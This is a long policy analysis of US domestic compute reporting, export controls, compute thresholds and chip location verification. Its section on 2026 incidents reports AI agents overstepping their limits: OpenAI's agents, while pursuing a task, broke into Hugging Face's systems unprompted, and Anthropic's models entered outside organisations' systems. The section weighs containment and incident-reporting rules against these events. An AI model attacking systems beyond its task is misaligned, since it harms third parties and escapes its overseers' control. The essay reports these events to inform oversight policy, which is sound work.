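DeepSeek made the American lead look shorter, which gives hawks who judge policies by their effect on that lead more reason both to restrict China and to avoid any delay at home. In the toy model, whose numbers are invented, a chip ban adds 5.5 months to the lead. That increases a 12-month lead by less than half but more than doubles a four-month lead. The reporting duty, counting the risk that it turns into licensing, shortens the lead by 0.4 months, which is about 3 percent of the longer lead and 10 percent of the shorter one.

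So V3 could make both policies seem more urgent, even though it provided no evidence that reporting had slowed an American company and little evidence about how well the 2023 chip rule worked.

A person can also accept just one of the two conclusions. Amodei called export controls "even more existentially important" after R1, but in June 2026 his company proposed letting the government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. Sacks wanted fewer rules at home, but in his response to Kimi K3 he listed exports among the things that would help America win. The full hawkish position combines Amodei's support for export controls with Sacks's support for deregulation.

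Zilan Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that many people in Washington are still in the "DeepSeek shock" of early 2025, even though evaluations have consistently found Chinese models behind. Several people there told Qian that stricter export controls would widen the US lead and so make it easier to slow AI development at home. Nobody had a clear answer when Qian asked how large a lead would be enough.

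Slowing development would reduce the lead much more than filing a quarterly report would. But a hawk who can't say how large a lead is enough can object to even a small reduction, whether the lead was last measured at four months or nine.

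## The national-security case for domestic compute reporting

Someone who objects to losing three days of the American lead over China should worry much more about losing months of it in a single theft. That gives supporters of domestic reporting an argument that works on people with no interest in AI safety. Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored the GAIN AI Act and the AI Overwatch Act, has raised much of it himself. In a May 2026 letter to five senior officials, published as *Senator Banks Calls for Strong AI Oversight* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), he asked when AI companies should have to give the government national security information, and how they should notify it if China stole a model's weights. He did not propose a reporting duty, and he warned against heavy-handed rules that would give up the American lead.

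### Knowing which companies have what

BIS made a military case for the reporting rule it proposed in 2024. Its Federal Register notice mentions that makers of signals-intelligence equipment use AI to filter out noise and that cybersecurity companies use it to detect attacks. BIS expected other countries to build the most capable models into their defence systems, so it wanted to know how many American companies could supply such models and how reliable and secure the models were. The Defense Department could use this information to choose suppliers, and BIS could use it to identify kinds of models that the military needed but nobody was building.

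The government can already learn some of what compute reporting would reveal in other ways, such as by questioning its own contractors. Under Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, developers may also give agencies access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). Andy Ogles, the Tennessee Republican who chairs a House cybersecurity subcommittee, welcomed the order. He said the government "cannot be the last to understand" what these models can do, according to the transcript in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026).

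Developers can use a model internally for months before they release it, and they may never release it. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Acharya and Delaney cite an OpenAI model that reached gold-medal level in a leading mathematics competition while its release was still months away. They consider such models both America's greatest technological advantage and a neglected vulnerability. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, calls them "undisclosed models" and wants the government to close what it sees as a loophole.

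Compute reporting would help here because BIS's proposal covered any training run above the threshold in the next six months, whether or not the company planned to release the result. This should matter to Banks because he thinks the most important milestone may be an AI system that is better than humans at AI research, and he wants America to reach it before China. A company that built such a system might well use it internally first. Officials could not tell that from the size of a training run, but they would know which company to ask. Americans for Responsible Innovation, Brad Carson's group, wants to go further and make companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

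### Theft of model weights

Alper's Reuters article, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, reports few known thefts of model weights, compared with many reports of distillation. That is only mildly reassuring, since a company may not notice a careful theft. According to *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses*, from the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute said at a House hearing that the United States could not protect its weights if the Chinese Communist Party decided to steal them.

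The Institute for Progress describes AI developers' underinvestment in security as a market failure. Developers are racing each other, and one that spent enough on security to keep out China's best state hackers would risk falling behind. The harm from a theft would also fall largely on the rest of the country.

Executive Order 14110 required AI companies to report how they protected their model weights. BIS could have used these reports to compare the companies' protections and warn the one with the weakest. No company can make this comparison itself because it doesn't know how its rivals guard their weights.

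The toy model of the American lead can include this. Suppose a theft would cost 12 months of lead, and reporting lowers its probability by 5 percentage points. The expected saving is:

0.05 x 12 = 0.6 months

The reporting duty itself shortens the lead by 0.1 months, but its net effect is to lengthen the lead by half a month. The risk that reporting turns into licensing raises the loss to 0.4 months, and the lead still grows.

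These invented numbers favor the case for reporting, however. The American lead in the model is twelve months in total, and the real one may be shorter. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models six and a half months behind, on average across dozens of tests. A theft can't erase more than the existing lead, though undisclosed models may make that lead longer than public tests suggest. China would also need chips to run a stolen model and train its successor, and 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has about 16 times China's AI computing power.

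A five-percentage-point reduction in the chance of theft is also a lot to expect from reporting. Suppose the chance of a theft is 20 percent. If reports reveal the weakness half the time, the company fixes it in half of those cases, and half of the fixes would stop the thief, then reporting lowers the chance by 0.2 x 0.5 x 0.5 x 0.5, or 2.5 percentage points.

| Cut in the chance of theft | Lead lost in a theft | Saving | Net gain if reporting costs 0.1 months | Net gain if it costs 0.4 months |
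|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5 points** | 12 months | 0.60 | +0.50 | +0.20 |
| **5 points** | 6.5 months | 0.33 | +0.23 | -0.08 |
| **2.5 points** | 12 months | 0.30 | +0.20 | -0.10 |
| **2.5 points** | 6.5 months | 0.16 | +0.06 | -0.24 |

The reporting duty passes in every row if it does not lead to licensing. If a hawk also counts the risk that it will, the duty passes only with the most generous numbers, so a law that ruled out licensing could do more to persuade that hawk than better evidence about theft.

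Critics usually reply that reporting doesn't itself make companies more secure. BIS could not have ordered a company to improve its security, and some improvements would not keep out a determined state anyway. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call security against a superpower implausible. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when they wrote the paper. They think closing every route for espionage could take years and would push out foreign talent, since more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals.

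They would aim instead to stop well-resourced terrorists and insiders who want to publish the weights. To do this, they recommend mandatory penetration tests, in which hired hackers try to break in, and a programme for sharing intelligence about hackers and risky employees. A penetration test can find holes that a company doesn't know about and so couldn't describe in a written report. Reports could still support the tests by showing the government which companies to test first.

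The Pentagon can also set security conditions for its suppliers. According to Ferraro's *CMMC For AI?* (2026), the defence law for fiscal 2026 required it to write security rules for the AI it buys, including the model weights. In September 2026 Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced a bill that would place large suppliers under a duty close to the old reporting requirement. They would have to report how they vet staff, control access and prevent the theft of weights, according to the Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). They would also have to recertify this at least every 90 days, about as often as BIS wanted its reports.

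The bill applies only to a company that has or seeks Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million, and only if that company or the developer of the model it uses has spent at least $1 billion on AI research in three years. This leaves out any developer that doesn't sell to the Pentagon, directly or through another company. In May 2026, the Pentagon left Anthropic out of its agreements with eight companies during a dispute over military use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic's model weights would be just as useful to China whether or not the company sells to the Pentagon.

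### Chips and Chinese customers

*Superintelligence Strategy* compares advanced chips to enriched uranium and proposes that the government track each chip. Sellers would apply to BIS or a similar agency for a licence naming the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers. Companies with a good record could be exempt if they reported every resale or move, and inspectors would check the chips' locations against the records.

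Hendrycks and colleagues present accounting for every AI chip as an export control meant to keep chips from terrorists and small pariah states. But such a system would be hard to run without including the United States, which has received most of the world's AI compute since 2022, and smuggling can start with an American reseller. A hawk who wants the whole system therefore has to accept some record-keeping on American chip owners. This record-keeping differs from reporting training runs, which their paper does not propose. For developers, the paper prefers mandatory government tests of safeguards and legal liability over licensing.

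BIS's 2024 proposal would have closed only a small part of the gap that the remote-access rule leaves for Chinese companies renting chips inside the United States. BIS could have asked the owner of a large cluster about its customers on national-security grounds. Whether a customer had to report its own training runs would have depended on where it was located. A Chinese company's subsidiary in California would have had to report a run above the threshold, but a subsidiary in Singapore would not, even if both rented the same data centre in Virginia. Export-control officials would learn much more from the customer-identification rule that the Commerce Department never finished.

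Neither kind of report would do much about distillation. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, a September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, describes Chinese developers who reach American models through cloud companies, resellers that strip out user information, and a grey market of proxies. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google served Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, which current law allows. These companies buy a model's answers, so a count of chips doesn't reveal them.

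Hawks also want to know which Chinese models Americans are using. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compared the use of these models to that of Huawei and ZTE equipment, which American phone companies kept buying after the House intelligence committee warned about it in 2012. Removing the equipment took years and cost billions. The committee found that Chinese models were widely used and hard to track, and it titled one group of its recommendations "Know What Is Running". Compute reports would help little with this, since a company can run a downloaded model on far fewer chips than a cluster needs to reach the reporting threshold. But it is hard to support tracking Chinese models and also hold that the government should not know what American companies run on their own machines.

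### Power, chips and war

For planning electricity supply, compute reports would mostly repeat what utilities and permit offices already know. Energy officials could use the reports to estimate how much power each cluster needs and add up the estimates across the country. By Sastry and colleagues' figure for H100s, the 101,000 chips at BIS's threshold would draw at least 126 megawatts before cooling. But the owner has to arrange that much power with a utility long before the chips arrive, and six months' notice from BIS is too short to build a power station.

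The case for reporting is stronger as preparation for war. If a blockade of Taiwan stopped most production of advanced chips, the United States could not quickly replace the ones in its data centres, and the military might need some of them. The Defense Production Act lets the government put its own orders first, but officials would have to know who owns the large clusters and where they are. They could wait to ask until a crisis began, but after Biden's 2023 order, BIS took 88 days just to send out its first survey.

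This is also close to what BIS normally asks other industries about production, supply chains and research. Its 2024 threshold was too high for a proper inventory, since a company with five unconnected clusters of 50,000 H100s each would have reported none of them. A reporting requirement designed for wartime planning would have a lower threshold and could leave out questions about a model's behaviour.

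### A baseline for judging China

Public comparisons of American and Chinese AI mostly use released models. Chinese developers publish most of their best models, according to 80,000 Hours. American developers may have better models that outsiders can't test, so the public figures could understate the American lead. Reports to BIS would let intelligence analysts account for unreleased American models, but the analysts would still have to learn about unreleased Chinese models through espionage.

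The figures would also help officials assess what export controls achieve. The September advisory accuses DeepSeek of extracting reasoning and other abilities from American models to train V3 and R1. To judge how much compute that saved DeepSeek, an analyst needs to know how much went into the American models, which their developers usually keep secret. Epoch AI publishes estimates and CAISI compares performance, but reports would give BIS the totals for runs above the threshold.

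### A central file as a target

Domestic compute reporting would put information that BIS itself called "extremely sensitive" in one place. BIS asked for advice on how to store it. The government has a poor record of protecting sensitive data. In the 2015 breach of its personnel office, hackers obtained the security-clearance files of more than 20 million people, according to The Cipher Brief's *The Front Line of the AI Race*.

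In the toy model, a leak-prone file reduces the saving. If it raises the chance of weight theft by 2 percentage points, the benefit shrinks from 5 points to 3, and the saving falls from 0.6 months to 0.36. That is still more than the 0.1 months lost to the duty, but less than 0.4.

A foreign intelligence service may not need the file, though. *Superintelligence Strategy* claims that a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone is enough to spy on AI projects at most companies. A foreign service could also get information from insiders. A jury convicted the former Google engineer Linwei Ding of economic espionage after he uploaded more than a thousand confidential documents about Google's AI supercomputers to a personal account.

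Some parts of the file would also do more harm than others if stolen. The locations of huge data centres are barely secret. Hendrycks and colleagues even want countries to be more open about data centres. They expect rivals to sabotage AI projects that threaten them, and think openness would prevent attacks on harmless ones. Descriptions of how a company guards its model weights are much more dangerous. BIS could leave those at the company and send officials to read them there, which would make comparisons slower but give hackers less to steal.

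### Will companies cooperate unasked?

The evidence that Chinese developers will try to copy American models is mostly about distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, and OpenAI told the House select committee on China about similar attempts by DeepSeek, according to Nextgov/FCW's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). Both companies and Google have since begun sharing information to detect distillation, and House Republicans want the government to help run a centre for sharing it, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*.

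In these cases the companies were the victims and wanted help. Banks raised the harder case in May when he asked what would happen if a company decided "for financial or political reasons" not to share what it knew.

Members of Congress have been writing to AI companies to find out how they protect their models. In April 2026 Banks and Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to nine companies. According to Grassley's office, they asked how the companies detect Chinese espionage, manage insider threats, secure sensitive model information and notify the government of threats. Ro Khanna later asked five companies about attempts to steal their model weights and how they defend against them, and told Alper that the billionaires in charge could not be trusted.

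Letters from individual members of Congress don't oblige anyone to answer, which makes them a weak replacement for a reporting duty.

### What the 2026 incidents show about disclosure

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Senator Jim Banks wrote in an August letter that the agents were trying to complete a task and that nobody had told them to attack the company (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models*, 2026). The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

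Anthropic then disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. Banks was struck that unreleased models were involved at both companies, since most products don't harm outsiders before going on sale. Meta and Google have reported similar behaviour by their agents, according to Alper.

Compute reporting would not have caught the Hugging Face attack. Under BIS's quarterly schedule, a notice would have been due on 15 July, two days after the attack ended and five days before OpenAI knew what its agents had done. The next was not due until October. If the model's training run was above the threshold, BIS might have known months earlier that the model was coming, and might have had the results of any hacking tests. That could have prompted questions about how OpenAI contained its agents, but a report on a training run doesn't describe the set-up of each later experiment.

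An incident-reporting duty would have worked better, but not perfectly. The Banks and Gillibrand bill would give contractors 72 hours to tell the Pentagon about an acute national security risk. OpenAI could not have reported its role before discovering it, so the delay between the attack and 20 July would have remained. The bill's separate list of reportable incidents also consists mainly of attacks on a company's models, such as espionage and theft, but at Hugging Face models carried out the attack. Lawmakers would have to decide whether an attack by models counts as an acute risk, or name it explicitly in the bill.

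Faster discovery requires better monitoring inside the company. After the attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, sought to add language on containing models to the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). The incidents support containment rules and incident reporting more directly than they support quarterly compute reports.

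A compute threshold could still determine which developers have to report incidents. Unlike the dollar thresholds in the Banks and Gillibrand bill, it would cover developers whether they sold their models to the military, sold them to the public or did not sell them at all.

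## Whether compute thresholds still pick out the models that matter

California, New York and Illinois use a compute threshold to decide which developers must report safety incidents. All three states took their threshold of 10^26 operations from Executive Order 14110 and enacted their laws after Trump had revoked the order. AI development has changed a lot since 2023, and critics argue that training compute is now a poor guide to what a model can do. They are mostly right about individual models, but a threshold still works fairly well for finding the companies that build the most capable ones, which is most of what it has to do in a reporting law.

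### A cheap filter, with tests to follow

A compute threshold can apply before there is a model to test, but only as a first filter. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes how tests of a model's abilities and estimates of the harm it could do then determine which precautions it needs.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, criticise compute thresholds at length but also explain why a law can't simply name the dangerous abilities instead. These abilities would probably emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure, and researchers still disagree about which ones to worry about.

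A compute threshold can include harmless models or miss dangerous ones. It can therefore be accurate enough for reporting but too crude for licensing. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold would have some extra paperwork if the rule required only a report, but could be delayed by months if it required a licence.

### Where existing laws draw the line

| Law | Training compute | Some of what it requires |
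|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | 10^25 | Evaluations of models that may pose "systemic risk" |
| **California SB 53**, 2025 | More than 10^26 | Incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |
| **New York RAISE Act**, 2025 | More than 10^26 | Incident reports within 72 hours |
| **Illinois SB 315**, 2026 | More than 10^26 | Yearly outside audits of large developers |

According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, the three states' laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which in practice means every major developer. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and said the three states were starting to create a de facto national framework.

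SB 53 applies as soon as a developer starts training a model above the threshold. But only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). They also have to send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. These summaries cover some of the undisclosed models that worry national security analysts.

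The 2026 hackings exposed a weakness in SB 53's reporting rules, not in its compute threshold. The threshold was low enough to cover companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, but the law requires reports mainly on incidents involving deaths, injuries or the "materialization of a catastrophic risk", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). An attack on another company's servers may not qualify. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to add loss-of-control incidents to those companies must report.

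### The same ability for less compute

Developers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with fewer operations. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years:

compute needed = original compute / g^t

If training efficiency triples each year, an ability that took 10^26 operations to train takes 10^26 / 3^2, or about 1.1 x 10^25, two years later. A developer could then use a ninth of the threshold amount to build a model as capable as the ones the American laws were written for.

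Nobody knows how fast the number of operations needed to train a model of a given capability is falling. The higher of the two figures in Amodei's essay on DeepSeek, 1.68 and four times a year, is probably too high because it includes better hardware, which makes operations cheaper without reducing the number needed.

| Yearly gain | Compute needed after two years | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
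| **1.68** | 3.5 x 10^25 | 4.4 years |
| **3** | 1.1 x 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| **4** | 6.3 x 10^24 | 1.7 years |

The largest training runs keep growing, by 4.6-fold a year in the main scenario of Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), or about 21-fold in two years. At that rate, a government that set its threshold at 10^26 when the largest runs were about that size would have to raise it to about 2 x 10^27 two years later to cover only the leading models. To keep covering every model with a given ability, it would have to lower the threshold to about 10^25, roughly 1/190 of the raised figure.

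The right threshold depends on what the government is worried about. The compute needed to build a model that can help a novice make a pathogen might shrink by two-thirds every year, unlike the amount of enriched uranium needed for a bomb. A government worried about such a model would want to lower the threshold over time, but it could let the threshold rise if its aim is to know what the leading American companies have, as the national-security case for reporting requires.

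*California SB 53* (2025) includes a legislative finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks that require another law.

A threshold near the frontier can still give some warning about models trained with less compute. If a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and takes about two years to become available at 10^25, the government has that long to prepare. It gets no such warning if a new method produces the ability in a small model first.

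### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

When governments first adopted compute thresholds, about 99 percent of training compute went into pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Caputo (2025) explains that this made regulation easier because regulators could track companies' resources to see which were scaling up, and could roughly predict the capabilities of the resulting models.

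Developers now put much more compute into reinforcement learning after pretraining. Industry observers quoted by Ball and Ramakrishnan put the stages after pretraining at 10 to 20 percent of total training compute in 2025, and many expected the share to rise. This compute still counts toward SB 53's threshold, which includes later fine-tuning and modification, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. But an operation used for reinforcement learning may add more ability than one used for pretraining, so two models with the same total compute can differ greatly in ability.

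Inference compute, which is used to run a model rather than train it, is a bigger gap in the thresholds. OpenAI's o1 gives better answers when it has more time to think, but the compute it uses to think doesn't count as training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that no existing threshold regime addresses inference.

OpenAI's smaller reasoning models are the best evidence against thresholds. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within a few months. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably trained o1 with more than 10^25 operations and o3-mini with fewer. If so, the European threshold would cover the older model and miss a newer one that is just as good in those areas. But the larger model came first and the same company made both, so an official who already had a reason to question OpenAI about o1 could have asked about o3-mini too.

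Lawmakers could try to add inference compute to the total, but a popular chatbot uses enormous amounts of it to answer ordinary questions. A high total would show that a model had many users without showing whether any of them could do something dangerous with it. *Beyond Training* proposes keeping training thresholds as a first screen and adding separate rules for models in use.

### Distillation and what counts as training

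Distillation also lets a developer stay below a threshold, because most of the compute went into training somebody else's model. According to an Institute for Progress analysis reported in *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), a 16-fold American advantage in training compute should give the United States a lead of about 13 months, but distillation cuts that lead by roughly half.

A 16-fold increase in compute is four doublings. If each doubling adds the same number of months to the lead, half the lead corresponds to two doublings. Distillation is then roughly equivalent to a fourfold increase in compute, so a developer could use it to reach the level of a 10^26-operation model with about 2.5 x 10^25 operations. That is above the European threshold but well below the American one.

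Regulators could count the compute that went into the original model, or "teacher", toward the total for any model distilled from it. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends this and notes that the European Commission has supported it. This method works when a company distils its own model. A company that secretly trains a model on a rival's answers probably doesn't know how much compute the rival used, and has a good reason not to disclose the copying.

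Ball and Ramakrishnan list other awkward cases:

- A developer generates artificial training data with another model. Does that compute count?
- A training run fails and restarts from a saved copy. Does the developer count the repeated part twice?
- A model goes on learning after release, so training never clearly ends.
- A covered model discovers a more efficient design, and the developer uses it to train a model below the threshold.

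They think that lawmakers could answer these questions but that states might answer them differently, even if every state wrote 10^26 into law. *Practical Principles* favours a broad count that includes repeated work and abandoned branches, because developers could otherwise leave out large parts of the process.

The counting rules matter most for models near the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 4.6 x 10^26 operations to train Grok-3, so no reasonable way of counting restarts would have brought it below 10^26. Epoch AI's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 ranges from 5 x 10^25 to 2 x 10^26, so whether the law applies to that model could depend on the counting rules.

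Fine-tuning a model typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute needed to pretrain it, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Someone who downloads a model's weights and trains it to ignore its safeguards is therefore very unlikely to cross a compute threshold with that work alone. The original developer's report would at least show that the underlying model existed.

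### Training at several sites

A developer can also split a training run between data centres. This doesn't change the run's total compute, so a company that follows the law still has to report it. But splitting runs does weaken the cluster threshold that BIS proposed, which applied only to chips joined by fast connections. A company that learned to train well over slower connections could divide its chips into clusters too small to report.

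The risk is greater under a system that has to detect developers who hide. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could restrain advanced AI, suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or lowering the size at which monitoring starts. Internet providers could also look for suspicious data traffic, and intelligence agencies could search for secret training runs. Lower limits would make monitoring more difficult and intrusive, as the paper acknowledges. The United States would not need these measures to identify Google or OpenAI under a domestic reporting requirement.

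### How many models are above the thresholds

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly known models trained with at least 10^25 operations, and another 22 that might have been. Many of the compute figures are guesses based on benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch AI tested it on models with known compute. Outsiders often can't tell whether a model reaches a threshold, so the law has to rely on the developer's own records.

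Forecasts of how many models will exceed the thresholds vary widely. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI forecasts about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80. Its middle forecast for 2030 is 235, but this falls to 61 if investment stalls and rises to 528 if AI spending booms.

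Mondaq wrote in July 2026 that only a handful of models exceeded 10^26 operations. Either the middle forecast was too high, or developers had not disclosed enough for outsiders to count the models above the threshold.

Epoch AI warns that a fixed threshold could become hard to use within a few years. This would be less of a problem if the law imposed its duties on each company rather than each model. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American firms at the frontier, and a regulator can keep in touch with ten firms even if they train 200 models.

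A threshold of 10^25 operations would cover models trained with much less compute. In November 2026 David Sacks, by then a former Trump adviser, objected that a proposed threshold at that level was about 100 times below leading models and would burden small developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. The arithmetic partly supports his objection. Using H100s at 40 percent of top speed and DeepSeek's assumed rent of $2 an hour, a 10^25-operation run costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. A 10^26-operation run costs about $140 million. But his objection is to a compute threshold used alone, and adding a test of company size would address most of it.

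### Thresholds that move

As computing prices fall, a model needs more compute to reach a fixed cost threshold. California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered models only if their training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. At the prices above, $100 million buys about 7 x 10^25 operations, so any model over the compute threshold would also be over the cost threshold. If prices halved, the same money would buy 1.4 x 10^26 operations, and some models over the compute threshold would cost too little to be covered. The cost test thus keeps cheap models out of the law as hardware improves, but it does not help the law cover efficient models that become dangerous with less compute.

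If a compute threshold stops picking out the models that matter, someone has to move it. California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have let a state agency do so. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have given the state's attorney general a similar power over the definition of a large developer, according to a California Assembly committee analysis (2025). By September lawmakers had removed that power to satisfy opponents. They had also raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, according to a later Assembly analysis.

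The opponents worried that companies could not plan around a threshold that an official might change, as they could around one fixed in statute. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, describes the same reaction to the federal FRONTIER Act. One early critic accepted that the bill would not kill open-source AI, but called it awful because a regulator could move its thresholds.

The Trump administration's June 2026 order on AI security set no compute threshold and let the director of the National Security Agency decide which models it covered. Companies can accept that discretion more easily because the scheme is voluntary.

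### Rules for companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose selecting companies by their annual spending on AI research or compute, then regulating each company as a whole. They take no position on how strict the rules should be. Ball joined the White House science office after writing the paper, so this form of domestic oversight has had at least one supporter inside the Trump administration.

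The main advantage of regulating companies based on their AI spending is that the law would not need to identify each risky model in advance. A company that spends billions on AI would stay covered even if it changed its training methods or released a small model like o3-mini. The rules could also address risks that aren't tied to any one model, such as the theft of algorithmic secrets or an insider sabotaging safety systems, which should interest China hawks as much as safety advocates.

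A spending test could also cover developers that a compute threshold misses. An American company that trained DeepSeek's V3 would have fallen far below the 10^26 threshold, but a spending test could have covered it if the unconfirmed report that DeepSeek had $1 billion worth of chips is right.

An expert group that Newsom convened warned in June 2025 that tests of a developer's properties, such as its number of employees, "may inadvertently ignore key players", according to the Open Legal Blog Archive. The group thought training compute might be the most attractive option for policymakers. It also wanted thresholds that governments could update and combine with benchmark results and the number of commercial users, according to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*.

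Revenue is a particularly weak test for a laboratory that doesn't release its best model, since the laboratory may have no sales. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal handles this better. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it would cover only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research spending exceeds $1 billion. A start-up that had only just raised $14 million for a training run would be exempt, even with the compute threshold at 10^25 operations.

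Company rules don't remove the need to measure compute. In November 2026, California's new expert panel recommended that developers disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The compute total for one training run would not show how much they use for that purpose.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that a company log all the chip time it uses, recording the user, chip type and purpose of each job. The company would publish the shares that went to improving its models and to serving customers. Dean and Larsen designed this to verify a slowdown in AI development, and they concede that their basic method is too easy to cheat. They think the error could be about 6 percent with extra audits. The proposal would require much more access to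 a company's operations than BIS's quarterly reports, and anyone who opposed those reports seems unlikely to accept it.

### Chip limits also age

Efficiency gains also weaken export controls. BIS's remote-access rule sets a limit of about 758 H100s. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, those chips could do in 2028 what would have taken about 6,800 in 2026. The argument that improving algorithms make a domestic threshold useless therefore also applies to a fixed limit on China's chips.

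Companies design around chip limits too, as Nvidia did with the A800 and the H20. BIS has to keep revising its performance thresholds as new chips come out.

Export controls can stay useful for longer than domestic thresholds as training becomes more efficient, because they are meant to preserve a relative advantage. If American and Chinese developers both learn to train models with a third of the compute, China still has the smaller share of the chips. A domestic threshold meant to catch every model with a dangerous ability will miss some once developers can produce that ability with less compute than the threshold.

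Chips are also much easier to measure than training runs. The figures behind a chip's total processing performance are on its data sheet, while totalling the compute for a training run requires deciding whether to include failed runs and teacher models. A seller can count the chips it ships, and an inspector can count them again in the data centre. Inspections can still miss smuggled chips, which may never reach the data centre named on the paperwork.

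## Checking where exported chips are, and what else the tool could do

Location verification can check where an exported chip is at any time over the internet, whereas an inspector who visits a data centre learns only where its chips are that day. China hawks want to use it to stop smuggling. Some AI safety advocates also hope that governments will later use it to monitor AI development more widely, which would have to include the United States.

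### How a timed reply limits a chip's distance

The usual method relies on landmark servers, which are trusted servers in known places. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how it works. The server sends the chip a challenge message, which should be new and unpredictable so that nobody can prepare the answer in advance. The chip signs it with a private key that no other chip has and sends it back. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

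Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second, two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. The signal has to reach the chip and return, so:

maximum distance = 200,000 km/s x round-trip time / 2

If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200,000 km/s × 0.010 s / 2 = 1,000 km away. A chip that answers a server in Singapore this quickly cannot be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away. Even a radio link, which carries signals at nearly the speed of light, would only raise the limit to 1,500 km.

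The chip is usually much closer than the limit, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay. *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016), a paper on checking where websites are hosted, cites about 5 ms of extra delay at the edges of the network. If the round trip includes that delay, a chip next to the server could appear to be up to 500 km away. Delays can therefore make an honest owner's chip fail the test, but they can't make a distant chip look close.

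A chip's replies to several servers narrow down its location, since it has to be within range of all of them. This works well for Singapore but badly near the Chinese border. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so a chip there would have to answer a local server in under 2 ms to rule out China, and the delay at the edges of the network is already longer than that.

### What the reply leaves open

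A correct reply shows where the key is, which may not be where the chip is. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key and leave a decoy to answer the challenges. They suggest identifying each chip by its small manufacturing differences instead. In their test of 24 Nvidia H200s, this fingerprint identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time, and every time when they used the better match from two runs. But each run took about 2.9 seconds. If that varied by only 1 percent, the reply time would be uncertain by 29 ms, which corresponds to 2,900 km. The method would need much steadier timing before it could replace keys.

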